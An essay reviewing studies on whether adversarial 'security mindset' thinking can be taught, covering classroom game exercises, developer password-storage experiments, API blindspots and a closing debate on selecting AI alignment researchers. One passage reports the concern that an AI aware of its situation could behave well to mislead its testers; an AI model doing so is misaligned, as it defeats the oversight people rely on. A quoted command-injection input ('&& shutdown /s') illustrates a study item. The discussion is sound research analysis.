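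A company keeps customer data on an old mainframe that it can't properly secure. Every weekend it moves the data to a safer server, so the mainframe holds little on Monday and about five times as much by Friday. An insider may steal the data on one of the five weekdays. The student has 100 hours to divide among the five daily logs, and each hour spent on a day's log adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a theft that day. The student earns 10 points for catching the insider and loses 1 point for missing a theft on Monday, 2 on Tuesday, and so on up to 5 on Friday.

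Thirty-three computer science undergraduates had already played the insider. None chose to attack on Monday or Friday, while 36% chose Tuesday, 46% Wednesday and 18% Thursday. Each day's score is the share of attackers who chose that day, multiplied by the points the company can expect if they attack. A student who spends 20 hours on Wednesday's log gets 0.46 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3), or about −0.18. A student who spends 50 hours gets 0.46 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3), or 1.61. A spreadsheet adds up the scores for the five days and rescales the total so that the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 100.

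| Hours from Monday to Friday | Reasoning | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | Guard the day with the most data | 0 |
| 7, 13, 20, 27, 33 | Match the hours to the data at risk | 41 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Treat every day alike | 43 |
| 0, 40, 50, 10, 0 | Expect the insider to avoid the obvious day | 83 |
| 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | Bet everything on the commonest choice | 100 |

Students who think only about the data will put most of their hours on Friday, while those who think about the insider will realise that he expects this and may strike earlier in the week. They might also know that people choosing from a row of options tend to avoid the first and last. A higher score therefore reflects better prediction of what other people will do.

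The perfect answer would be a terrible policy, though, because an insider who learned that the company checked only Wednesday's log could steal the data on Friday with no risk. The safest plan against an insider who knows the schedule is to spend roughly 7, 14, 21, 27 and 31 hours. Whichever day he picks, the company loses at most about a third of a point on average. But this plan scores 42, slightly less than treating every day alike. The exercise rewards students for predicting the choices of 33 undergraduates, so a careful designer who wanted a schedule that would still work if an insider discovered it would score badly.

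### Moves that nobody listed

Fred Schneider identified a more general problem with using games. *A User Experience Study of MeetingMayhem* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as calling adversarial thinking "the very essence of game theory". But he also points out that a game specifies every action each player can take, whereas in security, working out which actions are possible is a central part of the challenge.

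In the mainframe exercise, the company moves its data at the weekend, so the mainframe may well hold the most data on Saturday morning, just before the transfer. But Saturday isn't one of the options. The insider might also alter the logs, or sabotage the transfer so that two weeks' data builds up. A student who thought of all this would earn no extra points. Schneier's idea of sending ants to a stranger was also a move that nobody had listed.

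Predicting moves and finding new ones are different skills, and a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the other. Hamman largely accepts this. Under the three-part definition he wrote with Hopkinson, prediction belongs to strategic reasoning, which *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes as relatively easy to teach. Finding unlisted moves belongs to the unconventional perspective, which the textbook considers "more likely to be caught than taught". The two-hour experiment showed progress in strategic reasoning, the part of adversarial thinking that Hamman expected to be easy to teach.

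Prediction is still worth teaching. Hamman's (2016) dissertation, *Improving the Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Behavioral Game Theory*, used level-k reasoning in a program that decides where to put scarce protection, and an experiment with human subjects suggested that it worked. A company that knows its possible weak points but can't afford to guard them all needs this kind of help.

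Hamman and his colleagues also hope for a change of habit. In their 2017 article, they suggest that game theory may make students more sensitive to the human adversary, and in his 2022 slides for teachers, Hamman lists lasting "strategic-mindedness" among the lesson's main goals. The evidence so far consists of students' comments. Hamman and Hopkinson (2017), in *NSA Cyber Curriculum Development Initiative*, quote one student who had naturally stopped at level 1 and now wondered whether there might be a second or third level. Another said game theory helped because it meant no longer assuming the opponent was "a complete idiot". These students understood the lesson, but they were commenting on game theory itself, so we can't tell whether they would think of an adversary when nobody had mentioned one.

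### Katz's five class sessions

Katz spent six and a quarter hours on the module, compared with Hamman's two. The 21 students in his network security course covered it in five sessions. They did the mainframe exercise in the first session and later worked in small groups on games such as the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, in which an American general must guess whether a Japanese convoy will sail north or south of an island.

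Sixteen of 19 students improved their scores on the second attempt at the mainframe exercise. If each student had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least 16 going up would be about 1 in 450. Katz compared the average scores instead and got a similar p-value of 0.0012. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement.

Familiarity is a better explanation. The students had seen the exercise before, and people often do better on a second attempt even without any teaching in between. The module also gave them practice with a similar exercise about defending websites against attack. In the version on Hamman's slides, students divide 120 units of protection among six websites, which is nearly the same task as dividing 100 hours among five days. Katz calls the choices of the 33 attackers a "control set", but they serve as an answer key. To rule out familiarity, he would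 have needed a group of students who did the mainframe exercise twice and studied something else in between.

The survey at the end was favourable, but less so than the scores. About 88% of respondents agreed that the module helped them understand how a hacker thinks and how to defend against one, but only 69% thought it was worth the time it took from network security. A smaller share, 56%, said that a number-guessing game had helped them understand level-k reasoning, one of the module's main ideas. Most of the survey's percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so probably 16 students replied, and the 56% would be nine of them.

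### A comparison group and a swarm of robots

*The Impact of Cybersecurity Research in Problem-Solving Through A Swarm Infiltration Exercise* (Teed and Watson, 2025) compared 12 students at the end of a six-week cybersecurity research programme with seven high-performing members of university academic clubs who had no formal security training. Each student spent an hour watching about ten small robots, which identified each other by patterns of red and blue light and flashed green when they were satisfied. The students knew the robots could detect intruders, and had to plan how to slip a similar robot into the group.

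This was a better test of imagination than the mainframe exercise, because nobody listed the possible moves and neither group had studied the robots' algorithm. Teed and Watson rated each plan from 1, for a fixed routine, to 4, for actively interfering with the system. The trained students' plans averaged 3.25, compared with 1.75 for the other students' plans.

However, the ratings may partly reflect vocabulary. One researcher assigned them all, looking for key terms such as "analyze" and "exploit", which students are likely to pick up in a security programme. A plan to drive around as if searching and never seem to notice another robot received the lowest rating, while a plan to generate fake identification keys with an AI model received the highest. Nobody tried either plan on the robots, and the simpler one might well have worked better.

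The trained students did worse on one measure of understanding. Six of the 12 realised that the robots were checking each other rather than relying on a central controller, compared with six of the seven untrained students. The groups are too small to show that training hurts. The result is still strange, because the trained students supposedly had better plans, and anyone who wants to fool a check should know who is doing the checking.

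Even if the plans were better, the programme may not be the reason. Students who spend six weeks of their summer studying security probably already liked this kind of problem. Teed and Watson asked the students about their background but didn't test their skill at planning attacks before the programme began.

### An hour of MeetingMayhem

Huang and colleagues tested a game for complete beginners. Two players try to agree on a time and place to meet, while a third, the adversary, controls the network and can read, block or alter their messages. The first two can protect themselves with encryption and digital signatures. Nine students with no knowledge of cybersecurity watched a 20-minute presentation and played three 20-minute rounds, taking turns as the adversary.

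After an hour's play, the nine students answered two difficult questions about what an adversary would probably do. Five answered correctly, compared with 28% and 34% of students who had answered the same questions after a formal course in an earlier study. This doesn't establish that the game taught more than the course. With nine students, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%, and without a test beforehand, Huang and colleagues couldn't tell how many would have answered correctly anyway.

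One player invented a defence that wasn't among the game's tools. To stop the adversary from impersonating people, the student gave each recipient a secret animal to name in every reply. This would fail if the adversary could read the message that assigned the animal, but inventing it is closer to what Fred Schneider was describing than picking the correct choice from a list.

### First programming courses and AI tools

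Teachers have also started to bring adversarial thinking into first programming courses, but so far they have published more ideas than results. In *Rock Paper Scissors*, Servin, Karichev and Solano describe a project to build it into basic computing courses instead of teaching it separately. They say that students who adopt an adversarial mindset often feel a stronger sense of belonging in the field. That feeling might keep students in computing, but it doesn't show that they find more flaws. Young and Krishnamurthi offer their results from Brown as a baseline, and a project like this could use the same questions to see whether taught beginners do better than the students at Brown.

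Some of the newest studies use AI to teach, or teach students to check what AI produces. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) surveyed students before and after they received feedback on the security of AI-generated code. Among the 21 who answered both times, the number who distrusted such code rose from 10 to 15, and the number who gave no specific security reason for their view fell from 8 to 3. The second survey was optional, so students who cared about the subject may be overrepresented. They had also just read a report on flaws in AI-generated code, so it isn't surprising that they mentioned flaws. The surveys don't show whether the students could find new flaws themselves.

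In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students to see either a security flaw that an AI model had inserted into their own code or a textbook example of the same flaw. Random assignment is the best way to make two groups comparable, but the researchers then asked students how well they thought they understood the flaw. It would have been better to put the same type of flaw into an unfamiliar program and count how many students in each group found it.

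*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) found that students' confidence can be misleading. The students had to decide whether to approve "skills" for an AI agent, which are packages of instructions and settings, sometimes with a helper program. Before the activity, they rated themselves higher on making this decision than on any other item in the survey, but the researchers concluded that they weren't well prepared for it. The researchers suspect that the students were thinking of their experience with ordinary software. Afterwards, six students were more specific about what to check. The researchers think the students already had the necessary inspection habits and only had to apply them to a new task. If so, the lesson helped students transfer an existing skill more than it taught them a new one, though the evidence is again a small survey.

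### Why nearly every lesson seems to work

*A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* examined 142 papers on security training in organisations, a much broader subject than adversarial thinking. Most of the studies reported positive effects, across topics and methods. That probably reflects the number of studies that couldn't have detected a failure more than it shows that almost all security training works. Most weren't controlled experiments, their samples were often small, and the most common design was a before-and-after test with no comparison group. Researchers are also less likely to write up a lesson that had no effect.

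Many evaluations rely on what participants say about the lesson. In Švábenský and Cermak's *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (2018), students learned about attacks by designing games in which other students carried them out. The designers said they had come to understand the topic deeply, and the players rated the games very highly. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) argues for teaching through capture-the-flag contests, where players break into systems to find hidden text. It cites a course whose students found the challenges hard, though most said they had learned something new. Neither result shows that students got better at finding flaws, since a student can enjoy a game and learn new facts without improving at that skill.

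The delay before the final test also matters. Huang and colleagues tested their players right after the game, and Teed and Watson tested their participants at the end of the programme. Someone who has spent the past week thinking about attackers will naturally think of them in a test. Employers care whether that person would still think of attackers a year later, after months of focusing on deadlines.

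### A better experiment

A convincing study wouldn't be very hard to design. The teacher of a required computing course could randomly assign half the class to a few hours of adversarial thinking, while the other half spent the same time on another security topic, such as encryption. The halves could swap lessons after the final test so that every student got both. Using a required course would avoid relying on volunteers. *EduSOC* (2026), an evaluation of a simulated security centre, took a useful step in this direction by including management students as well as security postgraduates.

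The test should use a system that neither lesson covered, and students should not get a list of possible attacks. Examiners who didn't know which lesson a student had taken would count the attacks that worked. This would avoid the familiarity that may have raised scores in Katz's class and the impressive vocabulary that may have raised ratings of the robot plans. Testing half of each group straight away and the rest six months later would show how much of any gain lasted.

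Such a study would need more students than most of these classes had. A researcher needs roughly 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation, which would take an average student to about the 69th percentile. Kaminsky's proposed test of the cheating exam, with 20 students in each group, would reliably detect only gains of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a modest but real benefit.

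With groups this large, the researcher could also skip the first test, because random assignment would make the groups roughly equal at the start. Skipping it matters most in studies of what students notice unprompted, because a first test about insiders would prompt students to watch for them.

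## Whether people notice flaws without being told to look

To learn what people notice unprompted, researchers have to hide the purpose of the study. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) studied 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn. Each student had a working day to write the code that saves a new user's details for a fictional university social network. Ten of them thought the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use. The other ten knew it was about passwords, and their instructions asked them to store the passwords securely.

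As in Coral's example, secure storage means keeping a hash of each password instead of the password. It is also good practice to add a salt, a random string mixed in before hashing, so that two users with the same password get different hashes.

Seven of the ten prompted students at least hashed the passwords. None of the ten unprompted students did, although in interviews afterwards nine showed a basic understanding of hashing and six could explain salting. Three of the unprompted students had set a minimum length for users' passwords but stored those passwords unprotected in the database. One prompted student could explain neither hashing nor salting but scored six out of seven for security because he used a tool that came with his framework.

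In a pilot, some participants went back and fixed their code after reading the survey questions about password storage, so mentioning the subject was enough to prompt them. Naiakshina and her colleagues later extended the study to 40 students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that 14 of the 20 prompted students attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the 20 unprompted students, both of whom gave up.

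### Not noticing and not bothering

Storing a password in plain text doesn't prove that the programmer didn't notice the problem. One unprompted student said he hadn't thought of it until he filled in the survey, but most said the task hadn't asked for security, which could mean that they thought of it and left it out. One of the prompted students also stored passwords in plain text, saying, "I'm lazy." Of the 28 students in the extended study who didn't store passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer.

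In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that excuse by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration code for a sports photo-sharing site. Only one said he had suspected a study. Prompting still made a significant difference, but offering €200 instead of €100 did not. The code sent to the first 17 freelancers accidentally contained references to Java's security tools, but none of the unprompted freelancers in that group acted on them.

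*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina 2020) found that 36 developers at companies stored passwords significantly more securely than students did, but that prompting mattered for them too. Their better results could come from experience or from whom employers choose to hire.

So the students' excuse doesn't explain much. But these experiments still don't separate noticing a flaw unprompted from being willing to do work nobody asked for. They also use a textbook problem whose standard solution most of the students already knew. Someone who forgets a familiar rule might still notice an odd flaw like the one in the ant farm, though it seems more likely that people who miss the familiar problem would miss the odd one too.

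### Developers with AI assistants

An AI assistant could in principle notice flaws for the developer. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They told a randomly chosen half of the freelancers to store passwords securely. They also told half of each group to use an AI tool, though some didn't and others used one without being asked. The table shows how many hashed the passwords in their first submission.

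| Instruction about security | Used an AI assistant | Didn't use one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Store passwords securely | 22 of 24 | 8 of 16 |

AI assistants made no visible difference when freelancers received no instruction about security. Among freelancers who received one, nearly everyone who used an assistant hashed the passwords, compared with half of those who didn't use an assistant. The more conscientious freelancers may have been more likely to use AI, since the choice was partly theirs. The evidence for the effect of the security instruction is much stronger, because the researchers assigned the instruction at random.

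Yardim and colleagues then asked freelancers whose code left passwords unprotected to revise it. Of the 32 in the unprompted half who got this request, 28 hashed the passwords. These were the same people doing the same job, so lack of ability can't explain why they hadn't hashed them earlier. They may have had to look up the method, but they could have done that the first time.

The freelancers were also poor judges of their own habits. Of the 40 who had been prompted from the start, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway. Only six of the 40 unprompted freelancers, who were otherwise similar, actually stored them securely. This is a good reason to distrust studies of the security mindset that rely on self-reports.

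Some students ignored a reminder about security that was on their screens. One asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got an answer that mentioned bcrypt, a good way to hash them. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt, and said later that security hadn't crossed their mind. The participant in these experiments who came closest to the person Schneier describes was a student who chose to look up hashing and salting without any instruction about security. That student got the only perfect score in the student study.

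AI assistants have improved a lot since 2024, and current ones may well hash passwords without being asked. That would protect the passwords, but it wouldn't mean the developer had noticed they needed hashing.

### Traps in ordinary code

*API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) examined what kind of developer notices a hidden flaw. An API is a set of ready-made functions that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. In this study, a blindspot is a misunderstanding of such a function that can let an attacker in.

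The 109 participants, 70 of them professionals, each read six short Java programs, four of which contained a trap, and answered questions about what the programs did. The researchers said they were studying how developers reason about code and didn't mention security.

In one program, a function changes the date on a server by passing whatever text it receives to the Windows command line. Entering "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s" changes the date and also turns off the server. Participants had to choose the correct statement about what happens when the function receives arbitrary text, which was that the function might do more than change the date.

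Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, repeated the study with 129 Python developers. In Java, participants answered 46% of the questions correctly when there was no trap and 29% when there was one. In Python, the figures were 74% and 36%.

Neither study found that experienced programmers did better on the traps. In the Java study, reasoning ability, working memory and mental speed didn't predict success either. The only predictor was openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. Each extra point on the openness scale raised the odds of a better score by about 18%. This looks like evidence for a disposition, and Oliveira and colleagues suggested that personality tests might help companies recruit developers.

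But openness made no difference in Python. Its effect differed significantly between the two languages, so the Python result didn't merely fall short of significance, and there is no obvious reason why openness should help people read one language and not the other. Among the Python developers, the only personal characteristic that predicted success was long-term memory. It was one of seven cognitive measures, and even if none of them mattered, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would look significant. An employer who selected developers for either trait would be relying on very thin evidence.

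The finding about experience is more consistent, but weaker than it looks. The published examples offer five possible answers, so a participant who guessed would be right 20% of the time. If everyone who missed a trap guessed at random, only about 11% of the Java answers and 20% of the Python answers came from people who had spotted it. A test this hard can't distinguish well between novices and experts, especially with only four traps per person. In the Java study, the estimated effect of years of programming was so imprecise that the data were consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. A further analysis of the Python results by Brun and colleagues favoured no effect, but it can't make up for a test on which nearly everyone does badly.

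Other evidence suggests that experience helps with some security tasks. Naiakshina and colleagues cite a study of 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, in which programming experience affected how secure the users' code was.

Experience in these studies means years of programming, not training in security. Programmers may learn little about security from ordinary work because they may never find out about a hole they left, whereas they soon hear about a slow program. The results suggest that people don't pick up the habit of noticing flaws just by doing the job, but they don't show whether a course could teach it.

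The test also gave developers some prompting. In one Python example, they had to say what would happen if the user typed a particular system command instead of a file name. Even a developer who would never have thought of trying that command could work out the answer.

### Why lessons don't carry over

A student who learns to notice one kind of flaw may still not recognise it in a different setting. In the classic demonstration, *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

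Only about 10% of people think of this unaided. Some participants first read a story about a general who can't send his whole army down one road to a fortress because the road is mined. He splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads. About 30% of these participants then solved the problem, and about 75% did when the experimenters said that the story might help. So for many people, the difficulty was thinking of the story, even though they had read it only minutes before.

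This closely resembles the gap in the password studies, but a single story is much less preparation than a course. Gick and Holyoak later found that people who compared two such stories were more likely to use the idea unprompted. This is a reason to prefer courses like Kohno's, in which students review many different objects, to a module that teaches a single type of attack.

Research on debiasing, which means training people to avoid common errors of judgement, also provides some encouraging evidence. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. As part of their normal coursework, the students also had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a series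 of engine failures. Nobody told them this was connected to the training. The case was modelled on the space shuttle Challenger launch, and its data left out the races where nothing had gone wrong, which a careful student would ask to see. Students who had already been trained, in some cases weeks earlier, were less likely to make the bad decision to race than students who hadn't yet been trained.

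This is close to what a security teacher hopes for, because the case was about a different subject, came after a delay and contained no reminder. But the students knew they had a difficult decision to make, which gave them a reason to look hard at the evidence. A programmer who saves a password, or someone at a bank who picks a return address, usually doesn't think there is anything to decide. The students were also tested within weeks, and Oliveira and colleagues cite research that a single, time-limited security awareness programme for developers generally has no lasting effect.

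### Supplying the prompt with a checklist

A company that can't rely on its developers to look for flaws out of habit could always ask them to. It could put "Are the passwords hashed?" on a checklist, or require a colleague to review each program's security before release.

The password studies are good evidence for this approach. A single request was enough for 28 of the 32 unprompted freelancers, and the request can come from software. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an experiment in which a programming tool showed a warning with advice when a developer wrote insecure code, and 73% of those who saw it improved their code. Large companies can also have a separate team look for flaws, as Google does, though few companies can afford that.

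However, a prompt to stop and think isn't much use unless it is specific enough to make people think about security. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) tested whether developers would store passwords more securely if they first had to write a specification, a description of what the program should do. Writing one helped only slightly. Across the study, 38% of developers hashed the passwords and 14% salted them.

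Even a specific prompt doesn't guarantee a good answer. Six of the 41 freelancers who were asked to fix their passwords never resubmitted. Several of them believed the passwords were already safe because they had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in a moment. A better checklist would name acceptable methods, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

The more serious limit is that a checklist covers only the kinds of failure somebody has already thought of. Fiserv could now add "Do we own every domain in our emails?" to its list, but it had no particular reason to ask that before Abraham Vegh noticed the problem. A broader question, such as "How could someone misuse this?", covers new kinds of failure, but it relies on the reviewer's imagination and on somebody thinking to ask it.

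Suppose a product has ten flaws, eight of them of kinds on a checklist. If the checklist catches 90% of those eight and developers notice 5% of the others unprompted, an average of 2.7 flaws will remain, 1.9 of them of kinds not on the list. Introducing the checklist would be by far the best thing the company could do, but afterward most of the remaining danger would come from flaws that only an alert person would catch. In a field where most of the possible failures are new, a checklist would help much less.

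### A study that could settle it

A decisive study could randomly assign people to a course in adversarial thinking, then test them six months later without mentioning security. The test could be an ordinary freelance job, preferably offered through an organisation with no visible link to the course. The researchers wouldn't necessarily have to pretend to be a company. Yardim and colleagues cite a replication in which developers behaved no differently when they thought the work was for a real company than when they knew it was for a study. The researchers would still have to conceal their interest in security and explain it afterwards.

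To test transfer, some participants would get a job similar to the examples in the course and others would get a very different one. If the course was about websites, the unfamiliar job might be to write the rules for a gym that gives members a free month whenever they bring in a friend. A member could invent friends, or two members could take turns cancelling and recruiting each other. The researchers would record whether participants mentioned the problem or wrote a rule against it. Counting mentions as well as fixes would help separate participants who miss the flaw from those who notice it but don't bother to fix it. Some jobs should contain no planted flaw, to show how often participants raise false alarms.

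After each person had handed in the work, the researchers would ask how someone could abuse the offer. The study would then measure both what people notice unprompted and what the same people can find when asked. If the course improved only the answers to that question, it would have taught a skill without the habit, and Schneier would be right about the part he considers hardest to teach. If trained people also raised more flaws unasked, but only in the familiar kind of job, the course would have taught a narrow habit, like that of the bank clerk who checks every cheque. If they raised more flaws unasked in the unfamiliar job too, that would be strong evidence that the security mindset can be taught.

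The untrained group could help show whether noticing is a stable trait. They could do two different jobs a few months apart and be asked the direct question only after the second. If the few who noticed a flaw in the first job were much more likely than the others to notice one in the second, that would support the idea of a rare disposition, innate or not. It wouldn't show that the rest couldn't learn, so the comparison with the trained group would still matter most.

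The study would have to be larger than most in this field, but still feasible. If 15% of untrained people noticed the flaw, as in the unprompted half of the freelancer study, the researchers would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% among trained people. Testing familiar and unfamiliar jobs separately would double the total to about 480 people. Paying each person for one job at the 2024 freelancer rate of $240 would cost about $115,000, not including the courses.

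The hardest part would probably be keeping participants for six months. If those who found the security course dull were less likely to accept the later job, the trained group would look more alert than it was. The researchers could reduce this risk by offering everyone the job on the same generous terms, and they should report how many in each group turned it down.

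## The argument for selecting alignment researchers

Nobody has run such a study, so anyone hiring alignment researchers has to decide without one whether to train people in the security mindset or look for people who already have it. Yudkowsky thinks the field needs people who already have it. He argues this in a 2017 sequel to the dialogue between Coral and Amber, and again in a 2022 list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

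### Systems with no rules to look up

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a start-up that raised $100 million to build trading drones. The drones will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods at prices they work out by machine learning. Amber worries that somebody will trick them into giving out money. Mr. Topaz, the head of the project, replies that of course he won't program them to give money to just anyone.

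Coral's advice depends on how new a system is. Someone building a simple online service can look up the usual precautions and use software that security professionals have checked, so ordinary paranoia may be enough. Nobody has built trading drones before, so their designers would have to invent the precautions, and Coral thinks that takes deep security. She gives up on Mr. Topaz as soon as she hears his reply, because he is picturing how the drones will work and not how they might fail. In her view, people who don't show even ordinary paranoia unprompted "cannot do security, period".

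This conclusion is hasty. In the password studies, most of the freelancers who weren't initially asked for security would have failed Coral's test, yet most of them protected the passwords once somebody asked them to. Coral could fairly answer that they could look up how to do it, while Mr. Topaz can't.

Amber suggests giving him an adviser. Coral expects that an adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient precaution and would soon run out of goodwill. For something as hard as a secure operating system, she wants three experienced security professionals with real authority, one of them a cofounder.

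Coral also doubts that Amber could find the right person. She borrows the start-up investor Paul Graham's idea that executives without good taste in design can't tell which designers have it. As evidence, she cites the many websites that require passwords to mix letters, numbers and punctuation. They accept "Password1!" but reject four random words, which are much harder to guess. Coral says that these rules impress customers and investors.

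Finally, Coral argues that advice does little for a project with the wrong leader. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at a million to one and supposes that tactful advice would improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one. The same improvement in the odds would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%, so it makes sense to choose the leader first and give advice later. However, Coral made up the million-to-one figure and has never met Mr. Topaz.

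### From drones to AI

Yudkowsky makes similar claims about alignment in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He says he worked out the dangers without prompting, and he doubts that people who waited for others to persuade them will do real alignment work. He calls the ability to notice such dangers "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he doesn't know how to train into others, and guesses that it is related to the security mindset.

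He doesn't think money would solve the problem. A funder could pay $5 million each to famous geniuses from other fields, but most of them would come from fields where researchers soon find out whether a result is good. They might do worse without that feedback, and the funder couldn't tell whether their alignment work was good either.

He also doesn't think that reading his list can make someone a core alignment researcher. In his view, a core researcher could have written it without being asked. His reason is that some of his analysis is bound to be wrong, and he believes that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list.

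His argument for selection comes to this:

1. Advanced AI is so new that nobody can look up how to make it safe.
2. Researchers must foresee its worst failures, because they may not survive to learn from them.
3. To foresee those failures, researchers need to notice problems that nobody has pointed out.
4. Nobody can teach people to do that in the time available.
5. So the field must find people who already do it.

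### Whether researchers must foresee the failures

The novelty of advanced AI is a matter of degree. Developers usually build a model by changing an earlier one, and they can study how the earlier one failed. Yudkowsky agrees that people normally solve hard problems this way. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to overcome with 100 years and unlimited retries. He worries about the "first critical try", when an AI is first powerful enough for a mistake to be fatal. The disagreement is therefore about whether failures in weaker systems teach researchers enough about the first system that powerful.

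Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but the possibility is plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. He also says it is hard to predict what a change to an AI system's development will do, because the process has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly violate some of them. If so, even a gifted pessimist will fail to foresee many of the problems, and developers will find them mainly by testing.

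Testing has its own weakness. MIRI's list includes the warning that an AI that understands its situation could behave well to mislead its testers. Somebody has to think of this before researchers trust the tests, but once one person has written it down, every other researcher can take it into account.

### Whether every researcher needs the habit

Members of Google DeepMind's alignment team made much the same point when they went through Yudkowsky's list. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), most of them didn't think researchers had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. On this view, a few people notice new dangers, many others work on them, and people who would never have written Yudkowsky's list can still use it as a checklist to examine a plan.

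Yudkowsky would reply that the dangers missing from the list are the ones to worry about, as with any checklist. That is a good reason to want some people who notice dangers unprompted, but not to demand it of everyone. He also wants leading researchers to look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others. A research group could require this, as long as its members can find flaws when told to look.

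Alignment researchers also differ from the programmers in the password studies, who thought their job was to make a registration page work. An alignment researcher's job is to worry about failure, so the work itself prompts them to look for it. That prompt is vague, since nobody can say in advance which failure to look for, but the question about misusing a class forum was vague too, and nearly all the sampled beginners at Brown answered it well. Noticing problems unprompted may matter more among the engineers who build and train AI systems, because they have to think about other things besides safety.

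Yudkowsky once tested his claim that others couldn't do what he had done. The most popular comment on his list said that many people could have written a similar list. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he challenged readers to write about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, which expands one of the replies, reports "a lot of great comments".

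The challenge couldn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky told people what to write about, and his claim was that they don't do this kind of thinking unasked. He set the challenge reluctantly and said he didn't believe in such tests, since he would fail many that other people built around something they found easy. The same caution applies to his list, because a researcher who would never have written it might notice dangers he has missed.

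### Whether anyone can teach it in time

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the ability is hard to teach is that he tried very hard to replace himself and failed. That is one teacher's experience, and he admits that he doesn't understand what he was trying to teach.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's own history counts against the idea that people either have the ability from the start or never will. He helped found MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to build advanced AI, and saw the danger only later. He may have had an unusual talent all along, but he took some time to apply it to the most important flaw in his own plan.

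A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a medical equipment company that seems to have learned to judge security talent. It put a developer who had moved into management in charge of security. He hired consultants, took training courses and went to hacker conferences, and after some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire good people himself. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an organisation without the mindset can train one trusted employee to recognise it. The same reader saw another company try this and fail, because its security staff grew tired of having no influence and left, much as Coral would have predicted.

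The words "in the time available" matter because the medical company needed years. If researchers have only two years before the critical try, a five-year apprenticeship is no use to them. Selection would be faster only if someone could already recognise the right people.

Some advice leaves newcomers to judge for themselves whether they are suited to alignment research. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* tells readers to come up with ideas, then doubt each one until they work out the fundamental reasons it can't succeed. It warns that people who can't do this won't contribute to the hard parts of the problem, and that some readers may not be "cut out for this research". Readers can find out by trying, but they may mistake a lack of practice for a lack of talent.

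### Whether the mindset suits the problem

The case for selection also assumes that the security mindset is the right one for alignment. Quintin Pope (2023), an AI researcher, disputes this in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He describes the mindset as a set of intuitions from computer security, and argues that machine learning works too differently for them to be a good guide. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model barely affects how well it works, but swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Making an AI model bigger often makes it more robust, while a larger program usually has more places to attack.

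Pope's more important argument is that alignment usually has no attacker. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, it will go on doing so, because no adversary is working to defeat it during training. Pope accepts that users will attack AI systems after release and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he thinks researchers should concentrate on not creating one. He also points out that the security mindset would be a terrible way to bring up children, our best example of giving good values to an intelligent being.

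If Pope is right, selecting for the mindset could fill the field with people who reject good ideas. He recalls that learning theorists used to explain confidently, but wrongly, why very large neural networks would memorise their training data and learn nothing general. A laboratory that had hired only people good at finding such objections might have abandoned the approach behind today's AI.

But Pope's definition of the mindset is narrower than Schneier's. Schneier noticed a flaw in how ant farms are sold, which has nothing to do with computers. People can look for ways a plan might fail without assuming that it will fail the way software does.

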